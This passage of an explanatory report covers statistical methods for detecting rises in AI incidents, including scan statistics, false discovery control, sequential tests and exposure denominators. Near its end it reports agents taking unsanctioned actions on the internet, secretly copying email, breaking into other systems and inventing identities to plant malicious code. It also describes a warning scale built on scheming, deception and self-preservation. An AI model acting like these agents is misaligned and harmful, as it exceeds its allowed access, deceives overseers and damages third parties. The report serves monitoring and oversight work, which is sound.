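3. Shuffle the dates among the cases and find the largest ratio again. Repeat this 999 times.
4. Rank the real ratio among the resulting 1,000. If it is in the top 50, the p-value (the chance of a cluster at least this strong when there is no real one) is 0.05 or less.

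Shuffling keeps every area's total and every day's total the same, so a hospital that is always busy can't set off an alarm. A rise that affects the whole city equally can't set one off either, so analysts have to look for it with a test on the citywide total.

In a year of diarrhea visits, the strongest cluster by home address covered 17 postal areas over two days, with 63 cases against 34.7 expected. Chance alone would produce a cluster that strong about once every 5.5 years. But when Kulldorff and colleagues first tried the method, several highly significant clusters came from missing hospital data. A monitor of AI news that lost a few outlets for a week could produce false clusters in the same way.

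For AI incidents, products or features could replace postal areas. The window can also move over a tree of categories, a method that *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* compared with the gamma-Poisson shrinker. For example, voice-cloning fraud might have three branches (fake relatives, fake executives and fake bank staff), each with four reports against an expected two. Under a Poisson model, each branch has a 14 percent chance of four or more reports, so none is unusual on its own. Together they have 12 reports against an expected six, and the chance of 12 or more is only 2 percent. A tree scan tests the combined category as well as its branches, and uses simulation to allow for the number of tests.

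### Untried on AI incidents

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied disproportionality or scan statistics to AI incident data. Research on where driverless cars crash may be an exception, since scan statistics are a natural way to find crash hot spots.

Other work comes close to finding clusters of related incidents. MIT's tracker charts each category's share of AIID incidents by year, but doesn't test whether changes in share are larger than chance would explain. Abraham and colleagues used a clustering method to group months with similar risk levels and trends, rather than incidents with a common product or harm. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted the FDA's reports on AI devices into 27 kinds of problem, which could serve as the columns of a disproportionality table.

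One obstacle is that AI has no standard classification of incidents, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. Another is that the number of incidents per deployer is small. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted AIID's incidents by deployer and found 39 for Tesla, 36 for Facebook and 28 for Google, with "unknown" next at 23. If a harm made up 2 percent of all incidents, even Tesla's expected count for that harm would be 0.8. The result for most pairs of deployer and harm would depend heavily on the shrinkage.

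The comparison group would matter just as much. Compared with the whole database, Tesla would have a very high ratio for collisions simply because the database includes systems, such as chatbots, that can't collide with anything. Other makers of driving software would be a fairer comparison, but a narrow group can hide a real problem that its members share. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The excess of heart damage reports could disappear when analysts compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. They recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

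### Bursts in a stream of documents

A word or topic that suddenly becomes common in the text of incident reports may reveal a cluster that no category covers. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, developed a way to find such bursts, originally to organize his own email.

His model is related to the hidden Markov models that detect changes in monthly counts, but it uses the time gaps between documents. The stream has an ordinary state, in which documents arrive at their long-run average rate, and a series of faster states, each with a rate that is a fixed multiple of the one below. The method finds the sequence of states with the lowest total score. The score is the misfit between the gaps and the states' rates, plus a penalty of γ ln n for each level the sequence moves up, where n is the number of gaps and γ is a setting, usually 1. Moving down adds no penalty.

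Suppose an archive has 100 gaps between reports that mention deepfakes, averaging ten days, and each state has double the rate of the one below. A two-day gap fits the doubled rate better than the ordinary one, reducing the misfit by 0.49. Each step up carries a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6, so it takes ten such gaps in a row to register as a burst. A ten-day lull in the middle adds only 0.31 to the misfit, so the burst continues through it. A run of 16 two-day gaps would reach the next state, at four times the ordinary rate. Short, intense bursts can therefore occur within longer, milder ones, as when one scandal falls within a year of heavy coverage.

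Kleinberg's method is difficult to use on AI incident reports for several reasons. It assumes that every gap between documents is longer than zero, but news stories often carry only a date, and several may appear on the same day. A steadily growing archive will tend to show a burst in its latest years, because the ordinary rate is an average over the whole period. A burst of documents may also come from a single event.

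### Grouping reports by their wording

Analysts can cluster reports by their text without first choosing a word or category. A language model converts each report into an **embedding**, a list of numbers that places it near reports with similar meanings. A **density-based** method then finds regions where many reports are close together. In a typical version, a report starts a cluster if it has at least a minimum number of neighbors within a set distance. The cluster grows through any neighbors that also meet this threshold, and isolated reports stay outside every cluster.

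Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) clustered AIID's reports in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*. They were business students at George Washington University, and AIID published their work on its blog without peer review. They made embeddings with BERT, an early language model, assigned topics with a separate word-based model, and ran density-based clustering. They then used a method called UMAP to map the embeddings in two dimensions.

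The map showed a clear cluster of self-driving car reports throughout the period studied. In 2015 and 2016, reports were sparse and mostly concerned robots, cars, and racism and sexism in search results. Reports about robots became less common after 2018, and by 2019 the focus had shifted to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. By January 2022, reports about bots, deepfakes and social media moderation were beginning to separate from the central mass. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI increased substantially in 2023. AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to limits in data collection, not to fewer incidents.

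This is useful as a history of news coverage, but it's weak evidence about harm. Each point on the map is a report, so a heavily covered event appears as a dense group of points. This especially affects cars. The autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied had 7.5 reports each on average, compared with about 4.4 for the database as a whole, so the self-driving cluster is prominent partly because journalists write so much about each crash. Even random points form some dense regions, and Chen and colleagues had no expected size for any cluster, so their map can't show whether one was unusually large.

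### How merging creates and erases clusters

To count incidents instead of reports, someone has to decide which reports describe the same event. Drug regulators face the same problem. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21.6 million records from the FDA's database and removed 3.4 million as duplicates.

AIID's editors match reports by hand, and researchers have tried to automate the work. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a search tool that suggests existing incidents similar in meaning to each new report. *RiskNet* (2026), which builds a dataset from news articles, finds a small pool of candidate matches for each article, predicts whether each pair describes the same incident, and then groups the linked articles conservatively. Conservative grouping matters because links can form chains. If a roundup article matches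 stories about two separate crashes, careless grouping will merge the crashes into one incident.

Either kind of error can change the result for system A. Suppose it really had 85 incidents, five of which involved harm X. That is 5.9 percent, almost the same as the 5.6 percent for other systems, so the PRR is 1.06. If one of those five was a famous case that entered the database as 16 separate records, the counts become 20 out of 100. The PRR rises to 3.6 only because the records of that one event weren't merged.

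In the opposite case, the 20 incidents are real and separate, but the software merges them into three because their descriptions are similar. Harm X then accounts for three of 83 incidents, and the PRR falls to 0.65. This error is especially likely in a genuine cluster, because its incidents involve the same product and harm and often happen in the same week.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined records from AIID, the OECD's monitor and another archive, AIAAIC, into 1,901 incidents. It used a language model instructed to keep records apart when in doubt, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for a catalog, but in cluster detection the leftover duplicates make false alarms more likely. Some merging decisions may also have no correct answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of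 more than 750 incidents by AIID's editors, found that some patterns of harm are inherently ambiguous to index. A practical check is to repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser merging rule, and to read the underlying reports if the cluster appears under only one of them.

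## Setting alarm thresholds when many series are watched

A company that splits its complaints by product, feature and language soon has hundreds of series to watch. Suppose it has 200, checks each one every week, and uses a rule with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per check. On one series, the rule would give a false alarm about once in two years, which most teams could live with. On 200 series, it gives

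200 × 52 × 0.01 = 104 false alarms a year

If ten real rises occur that year and the rule catches eight, the company gets 112 alarms. The sensitivity is 80 percent, but the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is only 7 percent. That share also depends on how often real rises occur, so the rule's error rates alone aren't enough to judge how far to trust an alarm. In a bad year with 100 real rises, the same rule would catch about 80, and 43 percent of its alarms would be true.

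### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is the **Bonferroni correction**, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week to 5 percent, the company would test each series at 0.05/200, or 0.025 percent. But Catelan and Biggeri note in *Multiple testing in disease mapping and descriptive epidemiology* that analysts avoid the correction because it makes real effects harder to detect.

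The Bonferroni threshold can miss many more real rises than the 1 percent rule. Suppose each real rise lasts one week and counts are normally distributed around their baselines. The 1 percent rule sets the alarm threshold at 2.33 standard deviations above the baseline, which catches 80 percent of rises that are 3.17 standard deviations high. The Bonferroni threshold is 3.48 standard deviations, which catches only 38 percent of the same rises.

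A less demanding aim is to limit the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of alarms that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995:

1. Rank the week's p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with kq/m, where m is the number of series and q is the acceptable false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and flag the k series with the smallest p-values.

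With 200 series and q at 10 percent, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0014, 0.0019 and 0.0060, the procedure flags four series. Bonferroni would flag only the first.

England's hospital regulator faced this problem on a much larger scale. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a system that could run around 200,000 CUSUMs, covering about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts. They preferred to control the false discovery rate, but doing so makes the threshold move with the data, which is hard to justify to the public. Keeping the rate below 10 percent usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001, so they fixed the threshold there.

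Here is how the four rules would perform on the company's 200 series, with ten one-week rises in the year.

| Rule | False alarms | Real rises caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per test | 104 | 8.0 | 7% |
| 0.1% per test | 10.4 | 5.3 | 34% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | about 7 | 4.6 | about 40% |
| Bonferroni, 5% per week | 2.6 | 3.8 | 59% |

A procedure with a 10 percent false discovery rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because most weeks have no real rise and any alarm in such a week is false. The rate is the average weekly share of alarms that are false, and weeks without alarms count as zero, which keeps the average below 10 percent. The procedure does much better when a bad update affects many series at once.

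### Using other series and other weeks

A **hierarchical model** applies to whole series the shrinkage already described for small report counts, and pulls each one toward the group's average. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, set out a simple version. Underlying rates vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, and each observed rate y varies around its own underlying rate with standard deviation σ. The estimate of the underlying rate is

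w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose AI services average 10 complaints per 10,000 conversations, and their true rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of τ = 2. A large service whose measured rate has a standard error of σ = 1 and a small one with σ = 4 both record 18. Shrinking each measured rate toward the average gives an estimate of 16.4 for the large service and 11.6 for the small one. If alarms are based on these estimates, small services will set off fewer false alarms, but a real problem at one of them will take longer to detect.

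Jones and Spiegelhalter also warn against flagging a unit just because it is probably above average. A large service that records 12 has a 96 percent probability of a true rate above the mean of 10. But some variation between services is normal, and once τ is included to account for it, 12 is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. By the same measure, the large service at 18 is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean and the small one is 1.8 above it.

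The company can also require persistence, acting only when a series exceeds its 1 percent limit two weeks in a row. This reduces false alarms to about one a year. A rise that lasts four weeks still has a 90 percent chance of detection, but the company will almost never catch a one-week rise. These figures assume that chance variation in one week is independent of the next. A data fault or a long-running news story can raise a count for several weeks and trigger an alarm as easily as a real failure.

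### Repeated looks at growing data

Repeatedly testing a running total, such as all complaints since a new model's launch, also raises the chance of a false alarm. A p-value of 0.05 has its usual meaning only if the analyst tests once, at a time chosen in advance. If nothing has changed, an ordinary two-sided 5 percent test repeated at ten equally spaced times has a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm. That chance rises to 32 percent with fifty tests and approaches 100 percent as the number of tests grows without limit.

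Abraham Wald's **sequential probability ratio test** (SPRT), from the 1940s, allows for this. After each new count, the analyst calculates how many times more probable the data so far are at a raised rate than at the baseline rate. Sampling continues until the ratio leaves the range between

β / (1 − α) and (1 − β) / α

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing a real rise. For α = 5 percent and β = 20 percent, the limits are 0.21 and 16.

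In the earlier CUSUM example, the monthly counts were 11, 14, 16, 15 and 17, with a baseline of 10 and a raised rate of 15. The ratio goes from 0.58 to 1.1, 5.1, 15 and 99, so the alarm comes in the fifth month. An ordinary 5 percent test on the running total would have raised the alarm in the third month, but without a valid error rate.

The upper limit works because, if the baseline is correct, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long they play.

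The SPRT requires the analyst to name the raised rate in advance. The **maximized SPRT** (MaxSPRT), which vaccine monitors developed, uses whichever raised rate fits the data best. For c observed events and μ expected, the logarithm of its ratio is

c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

when c is above μ, and zero otherwise. For the 73 complaints in the example, against 50 expected, this gives 4.63. Choosing the best rate after seeing the data makes high ratios more common by chance, so the threshold has to be higher than for a rate named in advance. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used MaxSPRT for monthly tests. In a trial that *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes, it found the known harms of four out of five drugs and gave no alarm for two control drugs.

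These tests assume that old data stay the same. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption", and it fails in AIID whenever editors add incidents to past months. Sequential tests also account for chance but not for a wrong baseline. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* therefore treats bias separately and estimates it from negative controls, which are health outcomes that the vaccine being studied is not thought to cause.

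Newer methods extend the betting idea to data that don't follow a Poisson model. An **e-value** is any non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. **Anytime-valid** methods accumulate e-values so that the analyst can look, stop or continue at any point without raising the error rate. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that teams rarely know in advance which way a generative model's behavior will shift. Betting methods suit AI services because they let teams change what they measure as they learn. They can still fail if the comparison data are poorly chosen. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes monitors that compare each new observation with everything seen so far. After a shift, the changed data gradually join the comparison group and begin to look normal.

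Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, combine this approach with false discovery control. They prove that any monitor with a finite average run length will eventually give an alarm even if no series changes, and if someone stops at that alarm, every change they report is false. They propose limiting the error relative to the expected length of monitoring instead. A company that accepts a 10 percent false discovery rate over an expected 52 weeks would set the limit at 0.1/52 per week, which implies at least 520 weeks on average before a false alarm if nothing changes.

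Their version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would then require an evidence score of 200 × 520, or 104,000, to flag one series alone. If 20 series rise together, each needs only 5,200. For a series that goes from 10 complaints a week to 15, the evidence roughly triples each week. The procedure would flag that series after about eleven weeks if it rose alone, or about eight if 19 others rose with it. If the company watched only that series, flagging it would take about six weeks.

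### Choosing a threshold from costs

None of these procedures can determine how many false alarms are worth tolerating. That depends on the costs. An investigation is worthwhile when

probability of a true rise × loss avoided > cost of investigation

The loss avoided is only the part of the harm that an investigation could prevent.

For a common, mild harm, such as a shopping assistant misstating refund rules, an investigation might cost $4,000 and catching a real rise might avoid $20,000 in losses. Investigating an alarm is then worthwhile only if the probability that the rise is real exceeds 20 percent. Under the 1 percent rule, the company would spend $448,000 on 112 investigations to avoid $160,000 in losses. With the Bonferroni correction, it would spend about $26,000 to avoid about $75,000.

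The result is different for a rare, severe harm, such as a health assistant that recommends dangerous drug doses. If an investigation costs $10,000 and catching a real problem avoids $5 million in losses, an alarm is worth investigating when the probability that it is real exceeds 0.2 percent. With the same alarm rates as before, the 1 percent rule costs $1.1 million and avoids $40 million in losses, while Bonferroni costs $64,000 and avoids about $19 million. The 1 percent rule wasted money on refunds, but it is the better rule here even though 93 percent of its alarms are false.

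The same reasoning can justify acting on a single report. Suppose one user reports that the assistant recommended ten times the safe dose. One report is weak evidence of a trend, but a 0.2 percent probability that the fault is real and will recur is enough for the company to act. The company can also look up the conversation and try to reproduce the answer, which is more informative than waiting for another user to be harmed.

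In July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recognized a serious incident without needing a baseline. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, they detected unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

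A near miss can also justify action. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, so a count of harms would have stayed at zero. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that US guidance from October 2026 defines such near misses separately and recommends severity scoring.

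### From alarm to decision

Once an alarm arrives, someone has to decide whether it's worth pursuing. This **triage** should start with the cheapest checks.

1. **Check the data.** Look for duplicates, missing sources, and changes in software or category definitions. In an early test of US vaccine monitoring, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had found. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* traces this to strong trends in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved.
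2. **Read the cases.** Ask whether they describe the same failure, whether the system plausibly contributed, and whether the users or tasks have changed. When British statisticians tested monitoring of family doctors' death rates, many doctors set off alarms for blameless reasons, such as looking after elderly patients in care homes.
3. **Seek a second source.** Complaints could be checked against error logs, or news reports against regulatory filings. For vaccine alarms from small samples, *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends a larger, well-designed study as the follow-up.
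4. **Escalate or close, and record the reason.** The record should state what evidence would reopen the case.

England's hospital regulator reviewed 85 mortality alerts internally between August 2007 and July 2008, and raised 42 of them with the hospitals. It also began to publish the reasons for closing cases. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust had been setting off alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed errors in how it coded its records, but an investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths. A data error is a tempting explanation for any alarm, so anyone who closes a case for that reason should be able to identify the error and show that the excess disappears once it is corrected.

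This order is too slow when an agent is still causing harm, so operators should stop the system before doing triage. Participants in a US government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Warning levels without counts

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes a scale based on kinds of evidence instead of counts. The approach comes from intelligence agencies. The scale uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behavior.

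| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators seen only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production (real use), or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
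| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The scale needs no denominator, and one well-documented case can raise the level. But its false alarm rate can't be calculated, and assigning a level takes a lot of judgment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scale to three disclosures from that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. In the AISI evaluation, an agent had invented online identities to get malicious code into an open-source project.

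IST rated the incidents Level 2 because they reached real systems and all involved unauthorized acquisition of resources. But it also found deception and manipulation in the AISI case, and three indicators in a single case is a criterion for Level 4. The scale doesn't specify whether a level requires all of its criteria or only some. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* stresses that every incident took place in an evaluation and none in ordinary commercial use, which is an argument for a rating closer to Level 1.

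Level 2 may have applied several months before the summer's incidents. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level, but they wrote that all seven indicators had already appeared in production as well as in research. By their table, that seems to be enough for Level 2.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by grading events by severity and persistence, from minor deviations to permanent loss of control. Because the scale measures how bad an outcome is, it gives less early warning than one that includes laboratory findings. Counting incidents can also show changes within a severity level. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports that users post on X. It recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială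 scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian story. But the Hugging Face attack also made the news in July, and the publicity may have prompted more people to post.

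## Denominators: separating more harm from more use

A rise can pass every test described so far and still reflect only growing use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, presents Stanford's yearly incident totals as accelerating harm, but those totals have no **denominator**, meaning a measure of exposure to divide them by.

### Choosing what to divide by

A good denominator counts opportunities for the specific harm, over the same population and period as the harm count. It also comes from a measurement independent of that count, so that an error in one doesn't carry over into the other.

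The first condition is the easiest to get wrong. Here is an invented assistant that sometimes gives dangerous advice about drug doses.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose answers | 50 | 60 |
| All conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Conversations about doses | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Dangerous answers per million conversations | 5 | 3 |
| Dangerous answers per 10,000 dose conversations | 1.0 | 1.5 |

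The rate across all conversations fell by 40 percent, but the rate among conversations about doses rose by 50 percent. The second rate describes the risk to someone who asks about a drug, because the new conversations were about other things, such as code, and could not have produced a dangerous dose.

Often no single unit is right for every harm.

| Unit | Harm it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
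| Users | Harm that builds up in a person, such as dependence | Someone who tried the service once counts as much as a daily user |
| Conversations | A harmful answer | One question counts as much as a thousand messages |
| Tokens (the word fragments a model processes) | Faults that can occur anywhere in the output | Long documents and code swamp everything else |
| Agent-hours | Harm from software acting unattended | A faster agent does more in an hour |
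| Tool calls (a model's requests to use other software) | Deleted files, unauthorized messages | Most calls only read data and can do little damage |
| Miles | Crashes | A freeway mile differs from a city mile |

If an agent speeds up from 100 tool calls an hour to 300 and its accidents per hour double, its accidents per tool call fall by a third. Someone deciding whether to leave it running overnight needs the hourly rate, while an engineer checking whether its individual actions have become more reliable needs the rate per call.

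Failures of the other two conditions are harder to notice. Abraham and colleagues divided autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database by miles driven in California, although a few of the incidents happened elsewhere. The OECD has judged incidents by their share of all AI news, but the two counts aren't independent because they come from the same outlets. A boom in business stories about AI would lower the share even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

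### Putting exposure into the model

The usual way to include exposure in a regression is

log μ_t = log E_t + a + bt

where μ_t is the expected number of harms in period t and E_t is the exposure. Moving log E_t to the left side gives log(μ_t/E_t) = a + bt, so this is a model of the rate, which starts at e^a and is multiplied by e^b each period. The term log E_t is called an **offset**. It has no coefficient to estimate, which amounts to assuming that twice the use brings twice the harm if nothing else changes.

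Using an offset is better than dividing first and analyzing the ratios, because it keeps track of how large the counts were. One harm in 10,000 conversations and 100 harms in a million are the same rate, but the first count could easily have been zero or three by chance. The offset also adjusts alarm limits as use changes. If a service normally gets two complaints per 10,000 conversations, we should expect 10 complaints in a week with 50,000 conversations and 24 in a week with 120,000. A control chart with a fixed baseline of 10 would raise an alarm at 24, even though the complaint rate hasn't changed.

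The model can't correct for a bad exposure figure. For their deepfake series, Abraham and colleagues used a negative binomial model whose offset came from GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software projects they like. They summed the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months. But people can star a tool without ever running it, or make many fakes with a commercial app without ever visiting GitHub. An analyst can check such a proxy by letting the model estimate a coefficient for log E_t. A value far below 1 suggests that the proxy is mostly noise or that harm grows more slowly than use.

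Abraham and colleagues' vehicle series has the better denominator, mileage, but few incidents. Monthly counts were flat while mileage grew, so incidents per million miles gradually fell. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving accounts for the incident counts. But the decline in the rate has a p-value of 0.27, so it could easily be chance.

### Estimating both numbers from public sources

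Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for cases where neither harm nor exposure data is directly available. It starts with a question in a fixed form, called SORT: among a Subject with some Opportunity for harm, how many Risk events occur per Timeframe? In their main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

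The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- **Tier 1:** direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
- **Tier 2:** a combination of partial sources and proxies.
- **Tier 3:** a range from experts.
- **Tier 4:** no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Comparing growth in harm with growth in exposure then gives one of four trajectories.

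| Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Trajectory | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating | Investigate urgently; consider regulation |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating | Keep monitoring; safeguards may be working |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating | Protect those still exposed |
| Falling | Falling | Receding | Continue as before |

The table has no column for total harm, so a problem can be labeled "Mitigating" even if it hurts more people every year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading the label together with the estimates it is based on.

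### The chatbot self-harm case

Incident databases were little help with the self-harm question. A search of the OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, they had one case and three. They therefore built Tier 2 estimates in three steps:

1. They estimated weekly US users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's reported user numbers, its share of web traffic to such services, and the roughly 18 percent of its users who are in the United States. This gave 34 million users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
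2. They multiplied by 0.15 percent, the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The yearly exposure came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They multiplied by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot responds badly. Drawing on OpenAI's test results, they assumed 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

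The result is 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by about 44 percent, which makes the trajectory "Mitigating".

To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues treated each harm estimate as accurate to within a factor of two and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5. They then simulated many sets of possible values and classified each one. The published weights are 58.6 percent for Mitigating, 31.6 percent for Unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for Escalating.

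These weights include a deliberate penalty for disagreement about the direction of the trend, so they are not simple probabilities. By the method's formulas, about 82 percent of the simulated cases are Mitigating and 14 percent are Escalating, with the rest too flat to count as either. The method caps the total weight of the four trajectories at roughly the difference between those two figures and assigns the remainder to Unclassifiable.

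A more serious problem is that the estimates of harm and exposure aren't independent. Harm is exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The 44 percent fall comes from the assumed figures of 60, 20 and 8 percent, and the user numbers only set each month's weight in the yearly average.

Those percentages are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 and 4 million could therefore be far too high. The trend would be the same if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor. For example, if the true share of bad responses were always a tenth of the tested share, there would be 240,000 harmful conversations in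 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the rate per conversation would still fall by the same proportion.

But the exaggeration may differ between models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its safety benchmarks around cases its existing models handled poorly. A new model can score better on these benchmarks without failing less often overall, because they include few of the cases where only the new model fails.

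OpenAI's own measurements also differ in size:

| Comparison | Fall in bad responses |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 models, test of over 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations | 23% to 9%, a fall of 61% |
| Same models, benchmark on self-harm intent | 12.6% to 6.7%, a fall of 47% |
| Same models, benchmark on self-harm instructions | 19.5% to 11.0%, a fall of 44% |
| Estimated change as OpenAI introduced the new model and other safeguards | 65% |
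| GPT-4o to the October model, judged by clinicians | 52% |

All five show improvement, and the 65 percent estimate appears to describe real use, so ChatGPT probably did get better at this. But the 52 percent fall in the last row is much smaller than the 87 percent fall implied by Mengesha and colleagues' shares of 60 and 8 percent, even though they also used GPT-4o as the older model, for the period before August 2025. The clinicians' judgments are also imprecise, since pairs of experts agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

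Using the clinicians' figure lowers the share of bad responses from 60 percent to about 29 percent. Harm per conversation then falls by only 19 percent between the two years if the improvement began in October, or 29 percent if it began in August. With the same uncertainty factors, Unclassifiable becomes the leading result, at roughly 55 to 70 percent.

Applying OpenAI's results to other companies adds another large assumption. By late 2025, other services had up to 40 percent of users, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini. If those services didn't improve, the original 44 percent fall shrinks to about 27 percent. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps with different designs. An average dominated by ChatGPT could improve while those apps got worse.

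Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. On the original assumptions, harmful conversations peaked at around 640,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024, when ChatGPT had a seventh as many users. The label "Mitigating", with harm up by a factor of 1.7, captures neither the July peak nor the later fall. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that ChatGPT's responses improved in the second half of 2025, and doesn't establish how many people received harmful ones.

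### Attacks and scams have no visible denominator

The method works less well when someone causes the harm on purpose. To know whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms are becoming more successful, an analyst needs to count the attacks that failed as well as those that succeeded. But attackers don't disclose their attempts, and firms rarely report the ones they stop.

The best source that Mengesha and colleagues found was a yearly collection of security incidents from the telecoms company Verizon. Among large financial firms, 87 percent of recorded incidents in the first year and 96 percent in the second were confirmed data breaches. These percentages are almost certainly high because failed attacks seldom reach the collection, rather than because nearly every attack works.

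Even the direction of harm was unclear. Breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon didn't know the firm's size for most of the sector's breaches. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had caught breaking its rules on cyber misuse, but that count is weak evidence of how many tried. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend.

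Complaints to the FBI give a rough measure of the harm from deepfake investment scams. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report counted the investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, about 4,400, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Most victims probably never complain. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, fewer than 5 percent of people defrauded in mass-market scams reported it to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

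The choice of denominator could reverse the result. About 96 percent of US adults use the internet, a share that hasn't changed since 2023, so complaints per internet user rose by about half. But the relevant denominator is the number of times scammers approached people, and security companies report large increases in deepfake attempts, including a 1,300 percent rise at call centers from 2024 to 2025. If approaches only doubled, the share that succeeded fell by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues thought a fall in the success rate was more likely than a rise, but the sources were too poor to support more than a guess, so they left this trend unclassified as well.

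### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

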